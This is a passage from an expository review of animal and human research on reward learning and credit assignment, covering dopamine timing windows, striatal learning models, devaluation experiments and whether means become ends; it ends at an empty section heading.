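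The review *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes the procedure. The researchers released glutamate, the chemical that carries the incoming signal, at a spine and made the receiving neuron fire immediately after. They did this ten times in about a second. After a delay, they activated dopamine fibres for about a third of a second. They repeated this sequence 15 times and measured the spine.

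Dopamine promoted growth only when it came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the start of a one-second burst of input. The review instead measures the delay from the end of the burst, so its window closes at about one second.

The mark is chemical. Cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule, activates protein kinase A, an enzyme involved in strengthening connections. In the neuron's thin outer branches, another enzyme breaks down cyclic AMP so quickly that protein kinase A becomes active only if dopamine arrives within the window. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect, with a window of "only a few seconds", in striatal neurons that have the D1 type of dopamine receptor.

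This mark differs from the eligibility trace in the standard equations, which is strongest at the moment of the event and then fades. In the slices, dopamine delivered at that moment did not make the connection grow. A connection therefore grows when its activity comes shortly before dopamine, just as a cause comes before its reward.

The window also roughly agrees with Byrnes's rule that reward has to follow within about a second. It makes the transfer from reward to cue more important, because an early signal such as the friend's "can't wait!" could trigger dopamine in time, while the smile comes far too late. However, the slices came from one region and the input was artificial, so they don't show that every kind of credit assignment in a living brain has to happen within two seconds.

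### From a range of movements to one

A mouse exploring a box moves constantly, so a burst of dopamine could strengthen many different actions. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) studied how mice learn which action triggers the dopamine. Each mouse wore a wireless motion sensor, and software sorted its spontaneous movements into about 35 recurring actions. The experimenters chose one action, and the system activated the mouse's dopamine neurons whenever the mouse performed it. There was no lever, cue or food to approach. The stimulation released dopamine in the striatum much as a sugar reward did, though somewhat more in the upper part.

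The 15 stimulated mice changed their behaviour after only 10 to 15 stimulations, while the 10 control mice did not. At first, credit spread to movements that resembled the target and to movements that had tended to come a few seconds before it, and both became more frequent. Very different movements became rarer. With more stimulation, the mice stopped making many of the similar movements and mostly performed the target. The similar movements had not triggered dopamine by accident, since the software misclassified another action as the target only about once in 98,000 stimulations.

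When the experimenters began to reward a second, quite different action, the mice switched to it and the first fell back to its original frequency. Random stimulation at the same average rate didn't keep the second action going, so the mice were responding to the connection between the action and the dopamine, not just to a general increase in dopamine.

Some mice had to perform two actions in order to receive stimulation. If the two were usually far apart in time, the mice refined the action closest to the stimulation before the earlier one. Value estimates in temporal-difference learning spread backwards in the same order, from the footsteps behind the door to the bell and then to the bus. An Allen Institute news article adds that mice learned more slowly when the actions were further apart. Rui Costa, the institute's president and the study's senior author, was especially surprised by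 how quickly the whole pattern of behaviour changed.

The initial spread may be useful, because a learner that repeats variations on a successful action can discover which part led to the reward. A person complimented on a joke might first talk more in general, and later tell more jokes of that kind. The mice had an easier problem than most people do, because the dopamine came immediately after the action every time. They also gave up the action once the dopamine stopped, apart from occasional bursts, so the experiment provides no evidence that they had come to value the action for its own sake.

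### Crediting the action the animal chose

The simplest models overlook a problem caused by the striatum's two main types of output neuron, one of which promotes actions while the other suppresses them. A rise in dopamine strengthens the active inputs to promoting cells, and a fall in dopamine strengthens the active inputs to suppressing cells. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, found that a standard model with these rules learns incorrectly from bad outcomes.

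Suppose a mouse turns left instead of right and gets a puff of air in the face. In the standard model, the active cells are those that promote turning left and those that suppress turning right. Dopamine falls, which strengthens the inputs to the active cells that suppress turning right. This makes the mouse even less likely to turn right, although turning left was the mistake.

In the simplest version of the model, an action's pull is the activity of its promoting cells (P) minus the activity of its suppressing cells (S). After the outcome, the pull changes in proportion to

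δ × (P + S)

Suppose the puff of air gives δ = −1. Turning left has P = 1 and S = 0, while turning right has P = 0 and S = 1. Both pulls fall by 1, so the mouse's preference for left stays the same. If falls in dopamine affect suppressing cells more than promoting cells, that preference can grow.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that once the animal has chosen, both types of cell for the chosen action receive a copy of the decision. If the copy adds 1 to each, turning left now has P = 2 and S = 1. Its pull is still 1, so the copy doesn't affect the choice. But that pull now changes by −3, compared with −1 for turning right, so more of the blame goes to the action the animal took. In recordings made during spontaneous behaviour, the two cell types were active together in the way this proposal requires. González-Redondo and colleagues' simulated striatum uses acetylcholine to solve a related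 problem, so this is not the only possible mechanism.

With the copy, the striatum could learn from actions that other parts of the brain selected. A person who goes to a choir rehearsal because a friend insisted, or after weighing the reasons, could learn to like it from the results, just as if habit or appetite had led them there.

For this kind of learning, dopamine would have to combine the reward prediction error with an *action prediction error*, which reflects how unexpected the action was. Lindsey and colleagues found a sign of this combination in dopamine recordings from one part of the striatum. In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues reported that in mice learning to respond to sounds, dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum during movement matched an action prediction error and carried no information about value. By manipulating this activity, they found that it strengthened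 associations the mice repeatedly acted on.

This complicates the second link. If repetition can strengthen an action without any value signal, reward may be needed to start a habit but not to maintain it. Someone who chose a route to work because it passed a bakery could keep taking it long after the bakery closed, without coming to value the route for its own sake.

### Predicting forwards or searching backwards

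Prediction-error learning works forwards, from a cue to what follows it. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which a reward prompts the learner to search backwards for events that consistently came before it, and dopamine regulates how much the learner learns from the search.

To choose well, the learner still needs to know how often reward follows the cue. It can calculate this from the backward count with Bayes' rule:

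p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose that in one week a woman hears footsteps behind doors 20 times and gets 5 smiles, 4 of them after footsteps. Footsteps came before 80% of the smiles. Smiles are a quarter as common as footsteps, so the chance that footsteps are followed by a smile is 0.8 × 5/20 = 0.2.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) supports the backward search mainly with an unexpected rule about timing. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and received sugar water about a second later. The groups differed only in how long they waited between trials. The researchers counted how many pairings of tone and sugar water a mouse needed before it began licking when it heard the tone. The last column of the table shows that number multiplied by the wait.

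| Wait between trials | Pairings needed | Approximate total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When waits between rewards ranged from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, mice that waited ten times as long needed a tenth as many pairings of tone and reward to learn. Removing nine out of ten rewards therefore did not change how soon the mice learned. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 pairings with one-minute waits and 3.6 with ten-minute waits. The rule failed for waits of an hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings. It also held for mice learning to fear a tone that came before a shock, when waits differed threefold.

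ANCCR implies this rule because the learner revises p(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, but revises the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. Bayes' rule gives a sensible answer only if these estimates cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one has to count ten times as much.

Mice with long waits also had fewer rewards a day, so they might have been thirstier or more attentive. Burke and colleagues gave another group one-minute waits but only six rewards a day, and these mice learned as slowly per pairing as the original one-minute group. Keeping mice in the apparatus for 55 minutes after their last reward didn't speed up learning either. Extra tones during ten-minute waits didn't slow learning, but chocolate milk given without a cue slowed it slightly, to 12 pairings. This suggests that the brain keeps partly separate counts for different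 rewards.

The researchers then played the tone every minute to one group of mice but gave them sugar only half the time, so rewards were about two minutes apart. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that were rewarded every time. When only one tone in ten was followed by sugar, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, compared with four in the group with ten-minute waits. However, the mice licked less in response to an unreliable tone, so faster learning does not always produce stronger behaviour.

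In the standard prediction-error model, a missing reward becomes disappointing once the cue has gained value, so the rise in dopamine at the tone and the dip at the missing sugar should develop together. In six mice given 50% rewards, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without sugar, but the dip appeared only after about 107. ANCCR predicts a late dip because it treats the absence of a reward as an event only after the learner has firmly connected the cue with the reward. Burke and colleagues concede that a modified prediction-error model could also produce the delay, if animals learned to expect the reward before they learned when to expect it.

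A related dispute concerns dopamine *ramps*, gradual rises in dopamine as an animal nears a reward. They are puzzling if dopamine is a prediction error, because a rise that happens every time should be predictable. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, played mice an eight-second tone before giving them sugar water. Dopamine ramped up only when the pitch changed steadily during the tone and the average wait between trials was 8 seconds instead of 55. The ramps appeared on the first day of these conditions and disappeared on the first day after them. Mice running down a virtual corridor also showed ramps only when the waits were short, though the change took longer.

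In ANCCR, memory of past events fades faster when events are frequent. The pitches near the end of the tone then get much more credit than those at the start, and dopamine climbs as the reward approaches. Other researchers explain these ramps as a signal that motivates the animal, or as a series of prediction errors that occur as the animal keeps correcting its estimate of how close the reward is. The effect of waiting time narrows these explanations but does not rule them all out.

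Both of these studies came from the group that developed ANCCR. In 2025, Qian and colleagues reported a result that is hard for the model to explain. They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then added extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour, and it triggered less dopamine. When a different odour came before the extra rewards, neither response changed. On a backward count, the original odour's link to reward should weaken in both cases, because the odour precedes a smaller share of the rewards.

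Prediction-error learning can explain the difference if the animal also learns a value for the time between trials. Unannounced rewards make that time more valuable, so the odour improves on it less. Announced rewards instead add value to the odour that announces them. The explanation depends on how the brain represents the time between trials, and modellers have some freedom to choose a representation that works. Burke and colleagues tested one prediction-error model that gives value to this time, and could not find settings that reproduced their timing rule.

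Neither model accounts for all of these results, but a prediction error whose learning rate depends on how often rewards come may do so. Burke and colleagues regard that dependence as an arbitrary addition, because nothing in the standard model explains it. On either view, credit reaches events that came before the reward, as the account of human motives requires. If the timing rule applied to children, though, estimates of a childhood's effect would have to give more weight to the spacing of hugs or compliments than to their number, and a rare reward could teach a great deal. Extending the rule this far is speculative, because it comes from thirsty mice and already fails at intervals of an hour.

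### Taste and illness

Some learning works across delays far longer than two seconds. A rat that eats a new food and becomes sick hours later may refuse that food from then on, even though it has seen, heard and smelled many other things in between.

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that timing alone doesn't determine which cues an animal learns to avoid. Their rats drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Some of the rats later became ill, from radiation or a toxin, and others received electric shocks. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not water that came with the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

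A general-purpose learning rule can't produce this result if it treats all cues alike. Nor would it be enough for rats to notice tastes more than lights, because taste would then have been the stronger cue in both groups. The brain must connect certain cues more readily with certain outcomes. Experimenters later found a similar bias in rats only a day old, which is strong evidence that it is inborn rather than something adult rats learned from earlier meals.

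Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) studied how sickness signals in mice reactivate amygdala cells for a recent flavour. These signals could let the brain link the flavour to sickness that comes later. Mice learn to avoid new flavours in this way but not familiar ones. The brain therefore has at least two ways to narrow down the possible causes of sickness, by type of cue and by novelty. Both make sense for an animal that has eaten its usual food safely for months.

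The learned link between taste and illness is a clear case of inborn wiring dividing credit between features that always appear together. Inborn wiring might do the same for an infant who sees a face and a lampshade together. But taste reaches the brain along a fixed route, and concepts such as honesty and hospital administration do not, so an inborn bias towards crediting them would have to work through simpler features that tend to accompany them.

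### Young birds that grade their own song

Unlike animals that learn from food, shocks or sickness, a young male zebra finch practises singing for weeks with no reward from outside his brain for getting a note right. He first memorizes an adult's song, often his father's, and then gradually changes his own babbling until it is close to that song.

Kasdin and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in young birds in Area X, the part of the basal ganglia used for singing. The basal ganglia are a group of structures that includes the striatum. Dopamine rose when a bird sang a syllable closer to the syllable's eventual adult form than his recent attempts were, and fell when he sang one further from it. These responses also predicted how the song would change. They are prediction errors because they depend on how each attempt compares with recent ones. An attempt that would once have raised dopamine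 no longer does so when the bird regularly sings that well.

The bird's eventual song is an imperfect measure of success, because a bird would end up singing whatever dopamine had reinforced, regardless of why. Earlier experiments with adult zebra finches help address this problem by playing noise over certain syllables, so that the bird seemed to hear himself make mistakes. Dopamine fell after distorted syllables and rose when a syllable that was often distorted was left undistorted. The signal therefore depended on how the song sounded to the bird, with no food or mate involved.

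This is the closest thing in animals to a reward for meeting one's own standard, and it bears on Turner's argument that genes can't attach reward to a learned concept. Each finch learns a particular song that his genes could not have specified, yet his brain produces reward signals that depend on how well he sings it. His genes seem to provide a place to store a model song and a way to compare his singing with it. If people have similar machinery, it could reward a pianist for an even scale or a writer for a clean sentence, even without an audience.

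But the finch's learning mechanism may be specialized for one skill, in a circuit devoted to song, while Turner's argument is about abstract concepts scattered across the cortex. The recordings also show what teaches the bird but not what motivates him. He might sing because singing well has become a goal in itself, because practice brings some other satisfaction, or because young male finches have an inborn urge to sing.

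## Animal behaviour experiments on whether means become ends

Experimenters find out what an animal wants by watching what it will work for. In a *devaluation test*, they make a reward worthless to the animal and then check whether it still seeks the things that used to lead to that reward.

The experiments test whether an animal keeps working for a cue after it stops wanting the reward paired with that cue. If it does, the cue may have become an end, as the third link of the account predicts. The animal would then be like the cook who keeps making elaborate meals after the company, the praise and the food have all lost their appeal.

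### Working for a light

Experimenters first have to show that an animal will work for a cue. A glossary in *The amygdala* describes the standard procedure. A cue such as a light repeatedly comes before food. The animal then gets two new levers, one that turns on the light without delivering food and one that does nothing. If the animal mostly presses the lever for the light, the light has become a conditioned reinforcer. *Value-modulated attentional capture is augmented by win-related sensory cues* gives a similar example, in which pigeons that regularly hear a food hopper operate just before they eat will later peck a key that produces only the sound. The paper also says there is some evidence that any change an action causes can be rewarding. A lever that produces some other cue is therefore a better comparison than one that does nothing.

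*Preconditioned cues have no value* reports evidence that knowing a light leads to food isn't enough to make a rat press for the light. Rats first learned that cue A came before cue B, when they associated neither cue with reward, and only later learned that B came before a reward. They could then combine the two facts to expect a reward after A. But they pressed no more for A than for a control cue, although they did press for B.

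Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, went further and made the reward itself worthless. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue. The rats pressed it, though they would have had no reason to if they had valued the cue only as a step towards sugar. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, considers this proof that the cue had become valuable in itself.

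Habit is an unlikely explanation, because the lever was new and the rats had never pressed it for sugar they liked. Habit is a serious possibility in many other devaluation experiments. Rigoli notes that animals usually give up a briefly trained action once its reward becomes worthless but often continue a long-trained one.

In 2008, K. A. Burke and colleagues supported the finding with a more complicated experiment on rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. According to Rigoli's summary, this region contributes to a rat's seeking a cue as a means to a particular reward, but not to its seeking the cue for its own sake. If so, wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end depend on partly different brain processes.

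Using illness to devalue a food can give misleading results. Byrnes, in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, retells a story about Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist who helped develop these experiments. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. A rat made ill by sugar could likewise press for a sugar cue because it hasn't yet discovered that it now dislikes sugar. To rule this out, experimenters have to let the rat taste the sugar again before the test.

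### One step further from food

Robert Rescorla reported a related experiment in 1980. Animals first learned that a light came before food. In later sessions without food, they learned that a tone came before the light. This procedure, called *second-order conditioning*, taught them to respond to the tone as well. When Rescorla then devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

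The tone had never come with food, so during its training the animals could connect it with the light, or with whatever excitement the light produced, but not with a meal. The light probably made them think of a particular food, and that thought lost its appeal when the food did. Rigoli concludes that the light was partly a means and partly an end, while the tone was only an end. This would also explain why the rats in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment still worked for a cue that had come directly before sugar.

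A learned fear can also outlast the fear that produced it. In an experiment by Rizley and Rescorla, rats learned to fear a cue that came before a shock, and then a second cue that came before the first. The researchers then presented the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still feared the second cue.

If this holds more generally, the value people place on something may depend least on food, warmth and affection when it is several steps removed from them. For example, a career in hospital administration has no fixed connection to any one innate reward, so losing the taste for one would not make the career worthless.

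But a stored value estimate would produce the same result without anything having become a lasting end. The visitor came to value the bus because it led to her friend's door. If the two of them quarrel by phone, her stored estimate for the bus doesn't change, because nothing has happened on the bus to correct it. It would start to fall only after further trips had disappointed her. Rescorla's animals also hadn't had a chance to learn that the tone was no longer worth anything. A devaluation test measures behaviour before such corrections take place, so it can't distinguish a lasting end from an outdated estimate.

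Rescorla also measured a learned reaction to the tone, not whether rats would work to hear it, and a rat may react to a sound without wanting to hear it. According to Rigoli, nobody has yet combined the two experiments by devaluing the food and then letting animals press a lever for the tone. If the animals pressed as much as before for the tone but less for the light, that would be much better evidence that distance from an innate reward makes a learned reward more independent of it.

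### What a full rat knows about food

Experimenters can also change what a reward is worth by making an animal more or less hungry or thirsty. In 1992, Bernard Balleine found that feeding a hungry animal often doesn't immediately reduce how hard it works for food. If the animal wanted food because it was hungry, the effect should be immediate.

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment by Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had eaten the pellets earlier, when they weren't hungry. After training, some rats got as much food as they wanted, and the rest stayed hungry. Balleine then tested them all with the lever disconnected, so they couldn't learn anything new from the pellets. Full rats pressed as much as hungry ones unless they had previously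 eaten the pellets while full. Rigoli adds that when the lever worked again, the full rats gave up after a few trials.

The rats seem to have stored a high value for the pellets while hungry and kept using it until experience taught them the pellets' value in the new state. Researchers call this *incentive learning*. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated the finding and reported that the effect of re-tasting the food depended on how much the rats had trained.

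Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, either when they were thirsty or after they had drunk plenty of water, and then trained them all, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. The table shows how much the rats pressed in a test without the drink, as a percentage of their pressing in the last training session.

| State when the rats first tried the drink | State at the test | Pressing |
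|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group differed reliably from the other three combined. Each group had eight rats, so the individual percentages are rough, and much of the difference comes from the group at 107%. A further experiment is more convincing because it compared two actions in the same rats. Thirty-six rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had previously tried one of the drinks when they weren't thirsty. When tested with plenty of water, they worked less at the action that used to produce that drink. A general loss of interest in the box would have reduced both actions equally.

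Because of incentive learning, a person can keep pursuing a means after the need it served has gone, even if the means hasn't become an end. For example, a man who has only ever gone to a certain restaurant hungry may book a table there straight after a large lunch. He may only be relying on an estimate of the restaurant's value that he formed when hungry, though an observer might think he had come to love the restaurant for itself.

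### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) found what seems to be the opposite. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. They turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third was followed by nothing.

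After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that made their brains respond as if their bodies were dangerously short of salt, a state none of the rats had been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never produced anything. They hadn't tasted salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it.

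The rats became more interested only in the salt lever, not in the sugar lever or the lever that predicted nothing. They liked the salt water when it returned later that day, but this didn't make the salt lever any more attractive. After several days of recovery, the lever became partly repulsive again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that earlier experience with the attractive sugar lever may have helped the rats see a metal lever as something to approach, though this can't explain why they ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

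The innate reward signal also seems to change with the body's need for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons. In rats that were short of salt, the same taste produced peaks in activity larger than those for sugar. This fits Keramati and Gutkin's idea that reward depends on how far the body is from its set points, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite in that way. But a change in the reward for tasting salt can't by itself explain why a lever became attractive before the rats tasted any.

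A stored value can't explain it either. Suppose the salt lever had a stored value of −2. In the standard model, it would stay at −2 until new experiences raised it, however much salt the rat needed. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the body's current state also affects the result:

attraction now = stored value of the outcome + log κ + γ × value of what follows

The number κ (kappa) represents the rat's current state. When the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the lever, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the stored value doesn't change. If nothing follows and log κ rises to 5, the lever's attraction goes from −2 to +3 at once. Adding matters because multiplying −2 by any positive number would leave the lever repulsive. But κ can't be a general boost, or the other levers would have become more attractive too. The rat must also remember that this particular lever goes with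 salt.

The rats therefore wanted something that had never led to reward. This depended on their innate need for salt and their knowledge of what the lever predicted, so repeated reward isn't the only way to make a learned cue attractive. The lever was also a poor example of an independent end, because it lost much of its appeal when the rats no longer needed salt.

Rats also differ in how they react to ordinary food cues. When a lever appears before food arrives in a dish, some rats, called *sign-trackers*, approach and nibble the lever. Others, called *goal-trackers*, go to the dish. Goal-trackers seem to use the lever mainly as information, while sign-trackers find it attractive. Two rats with the same history of reward may therefore learn different motives. Robinson and Berridge had tested most of their rats for this difference beforehand, and the salt lever attracted both kinds equally.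 This may mean the difference isn't fixed, but the salt water went directly into the rats' mouths, so goal-trackers had no dish to approach.

### Why hunger and salt give different results

The experiments differed in how soon the outcome was due. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as the lever withdrew. Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap before they could eat.

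Balleine's data suggest that this matters. Full rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Byrnes imagines them setting off towards the food, losing interest when they got close, and later trying the lever again. Hungry rats that had trained while full pressed the lever slowly but often opened the flap. The smell of food at the flap might explain this, but Byrnes reports that the researchers later studied the effect more systematically and found that tasting the food in the new state mattered more for actions further from the food.

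Byrnes explains both experiments with the learned predictors from his example of the salty cracker. A need for salt can make a forecast of salt attractive without any new learning, but he thinks such forecasts fade quickly when the outcome is several steps away. The general estimate of how good a plan is extends to much earlier steps, but it comes from past experience and doesn't automatically change with the body's state. His example is someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later, the thought of the romance still motivates this person to check the spelling in a cover letter but no longer makes their heart race.

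Robinson and Berridge instead emphasize the kind of learning involved. Their rats responded to a cue that had come before salt, whereas rats in the experiments that found no immediate change had to choose an action based on what it had produced in the past. A drug experiment provides some support for this distinction. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) blocked dopamine receptors in rats, and a reward cue no longer made the rats approach the food or work harder for it. As the title suggests, incentive learning depended on dopamine in a different way.

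The two explanations are hard to separate because a lever that pops out just before salt is both a cue and a sign that salt is near. An experimenter could separate them by adding a delay between the cue and the salt. If animals were then attracted to the cue only after tasting salt in the new state, that would favor Byrnes's explanation.

### When the reward never comes back

Conditioned reinforcers are subject to extinction. Rats that press for a light eventually stop if food no longer follows the light, which supports Byrnes's claim that desires fade when nothing maintains them.

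However, extinction may hide a learned value without erasing it. After an animal has stopped responding to a cue in one box, the response can return when the cue appears in another box, or in the same box after some time has passed. The animal seems to have learned only that the cue predicts nothing in that box, or has predicted nothing recently. This would also fit shard theory's emphasis on context. A woman who no longer feels anything when she passes her old friend's house might feel a rush of pleasure when she hears a doorbell with the same sound in another city.

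The evidence for this comes from learned reactions to cues. Rigoli says it is still unknown whether animals would also start *working* for an extinguished cue again in a new place. If they did, this would show that the cue's value had lasted, but not that it could survive without reward in every context. He adds that human ethical values, which tend to last through adulthood, may also be hard to extinguish.

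Avoidance can last for a long time without any obvious reward. Gross (2006), in *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward*, gives the example of a monkey that learns to press a button to avoid a bitter drink. It may keep pressing even though it never tastes the drink again. One explanation is that avoiding something bad is itself rewarding. An observer who arrived after the learning would see a monkey that seemed to want to press the button for no reason.

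Signals of safety may become rewarding in a similar way. If one sound means a shock is coming and another means it isn't, animals prefer options that produce the safe sound. Rigoli lists this among four ways a neutral cue could gain or lose value.

| What the cue signals | How animals treat the cue | Does this outlast the original reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Food is coming | They work to produce it | Yes, in rats that had been made sick with sugar |
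| A shock is coming | They avoid producing it | Partly tested: fear of a second-order cue survived extinction of the first |
| An expected shock won't come | They prefer options that produce it | Not tested |
| Expected food won't come | Pigeons avoided it in one study | Not tested |

Rigoli suggests that in all four cases, the reward prediction error during learning could determine whether a cue gains or loses value. Relief from danger could then create new ends, just as food or affection could. A child who always felt safe from an angry parent in the library might come to love libraries. Without a devaluation test, though, nobody knows whether an animal wants a safety signal for its own sake or only for the safety.

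### Rigoli's two steps

Rigoli uses these experiments to ask how people acquire their ends. He starts with a planner that has two kinds of knowledge. The *transition function* covers what each action leads to, for example that opening the fridge will probably lead to chocolate. The *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, such as 0 for the fridge and 10 for the chocolate. Most theories of planning assume that evolution filled in the reward function. Rigoli thinks that learning also adds to it, in two steps:

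1. A neutral thing repeatedly comes before a reward and gains a stored value of its own, through the kind of learning that temporal-difference models describe.
2. When the person or animal later makes a plan, this stored value enters the reward function, and the thing counts as an end.

After a person has eaten enough chocolate, for instance, the rustle of the wrapper might enter their reward function with a value of 3. They would then have a reason to produce the rustle even when the wrapper was empty.

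Rigoli argues that stored values can enter the reward function, and that defining the function as only what is rewarding to begin with is too strict. If the reward function can be learned, something learned must be able to enter it. A stored value is a good candidate because it belongs to the thing itself and doesn't depend on a prediction of what will follow.

His reply answers the objection about definitions, but explaining the result from Parkinson and colleagues may not require the second step. Suppose the cue has a stored value of 0.8, the lever starts at 0 and the discount is 0.9. When a rat happens to press the lever and the cue appears, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72, even though no sugar arrives. This positive error strengthens pressing. The rat would press more and more without planning to get the cue, and would slow down as the cue lost its value.

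One way to test for the second step would be to devalue the cue. After briefly training rats to press a lever for the light, the experimenter could remove the lever, pair the light with shocks, and then return the lever with the light disconnected. If the rats immediately pressed less, they had been pressing to get the light, but if they pressed as before, the light had only strengthened a response.

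A philosophical objection is that a cue may reveal a desire without being what the animal desires. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* treats learned cues as indicators of standing desires, and argues that these cues often set off reward signals in place of the things they indicate. On this view, the light might excite a rat because the rat wants food, not because it wants light. Devaluation makes this view harder to defend, since a rat disgusted by sugar presumably no longer has a desire for sugar that the cue could indicate. But the cue could still indicate a more general desire, such as one for food of any kind, which would remain after one food became disgusting.

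Rigoli also explains why evolution might have allowed means to become ends. Planning every action in terms of food and safety would be impossibly complicated, like planning a whole game of chess before the first move. If money usually leads to good things, a person who wants money for its own sake can stop planning there. An ordinary subgoal would also save effort, but it would lose its appeal as soon as the person saw that it no longer served the larger goal.

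Skinner thought that money would become especially valuable because it leads to many kinds of reward. Rigoli says that experiments have given this idea modest support at best. He has proposed that a cue's value depends instead on how many different *contexts* it leads to reward in, so money that a person can spend in several towns should become more valuable than money that they can spend in only one. Nobody has yet tested this systematically.

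An animal can see or hear all the cues in these experiments, but "respecting tradition" has no particular sight or sound. Rigoli imagines someone who has separately come to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, because each brought social approval. The person's brain might infer that all three involve respect for tradition, and start to value that respect directly. The person would then defend an old custom that nobody had ever praised them for following. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative and says it is unclear how the process would work. He also proposes that people can adopt ends by imitating others, which would not require pairing with an innate reward.

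## Laboratory experiments with people

An experimenter can tell a person in one sentence which lever matters, while a rat may need days of training to learn it. Researchers can therefore give people harder problems about which action earned a reward. They can also tell people that something worthless is the goal, and test whether it starts to work as a reward.

### Finding the right choice after a delay

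Maulhardt and colleagues ran an experiment with 142 people to compare combined and separate feedback, which differ much like vague and specific praise for a dinner. On each trial, a participant chose between two of eight abstract symbols. Four of the symbols gave points immediately, and the other four gave points two trials later. In one session, the screen showed only a total, so someone who earned 1 point from the current choice and 4 from the choice two trials back saw a 5. In the other session, the screen showed the two amounts separately.

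The researchers compared two ways of assigning credit. A targeted rule credits only the current choice and the one two trials back, each with its own prediction error. An eligibility trace also credits the irrelevant choice in between. When the amounts were shown separately, people's choices matched the targeted rule much more closely. People were 21 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose a symbol again if its delayed outcome was good rather than bad. The targeted rule predicted a difference of 20 to 28 points, and the trace predicted only 8 to 16. When people saw only a total, both rules' predictions were close to their actual choices.

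People who started with separate amounts picked the better symbol on 71% of trials, compared with 61% for those who started with totals. If reward works the same way outside the laboratory, words can change what it strengthens. A child who hands over a toy and gets a smile could credit the smile to many things, but if it comes with "thank you for sharing", the child can credit it to sharing.

The targeted rule requires some way to identify the choice that led to a reward when the reward arrives. Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, looked for such a mechanism in the brains of 20 people. Participants chose between two shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. In some blocks they saw the outcome of a choice after a delay. In others they had to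 make another choice first, so each outcome belonged to the choice before last. Participants credited the right choice in both conditions, but less precisely when they had to make another choice first.

The researchers trained a program to use brain activity at the moment of an outcome to identify the shape that had caused it. In the simpler condition, the program succeeded with activity from the orbitofrontal cortex and from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, though in each region the effect was clear on one side of the brain and marginal on the other. The brain apparently reactivates its representation of the cause when the reward arrives, as the mouse brain does with a flavour when sickness follows, so the two-second chemical window would be less of an obstacle to linking the two.

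The harder condition gave weaker evidence. When the outcome arrived, the program couldn't, on average, identify the choice that caused it in any of the regions the researchers had singled out. It could identify the choice still waiting for its outcome in a region at the very front of the brain. On trials where this waiting choice was clearer, it also tended to be clearer in the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus once its outcome arrived. This would be expected if the front region stores the choice until its outcome arrives, but the sample was small and the researchers didn't disrupt the region to test whether learning suffered.

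### Crediting the right person

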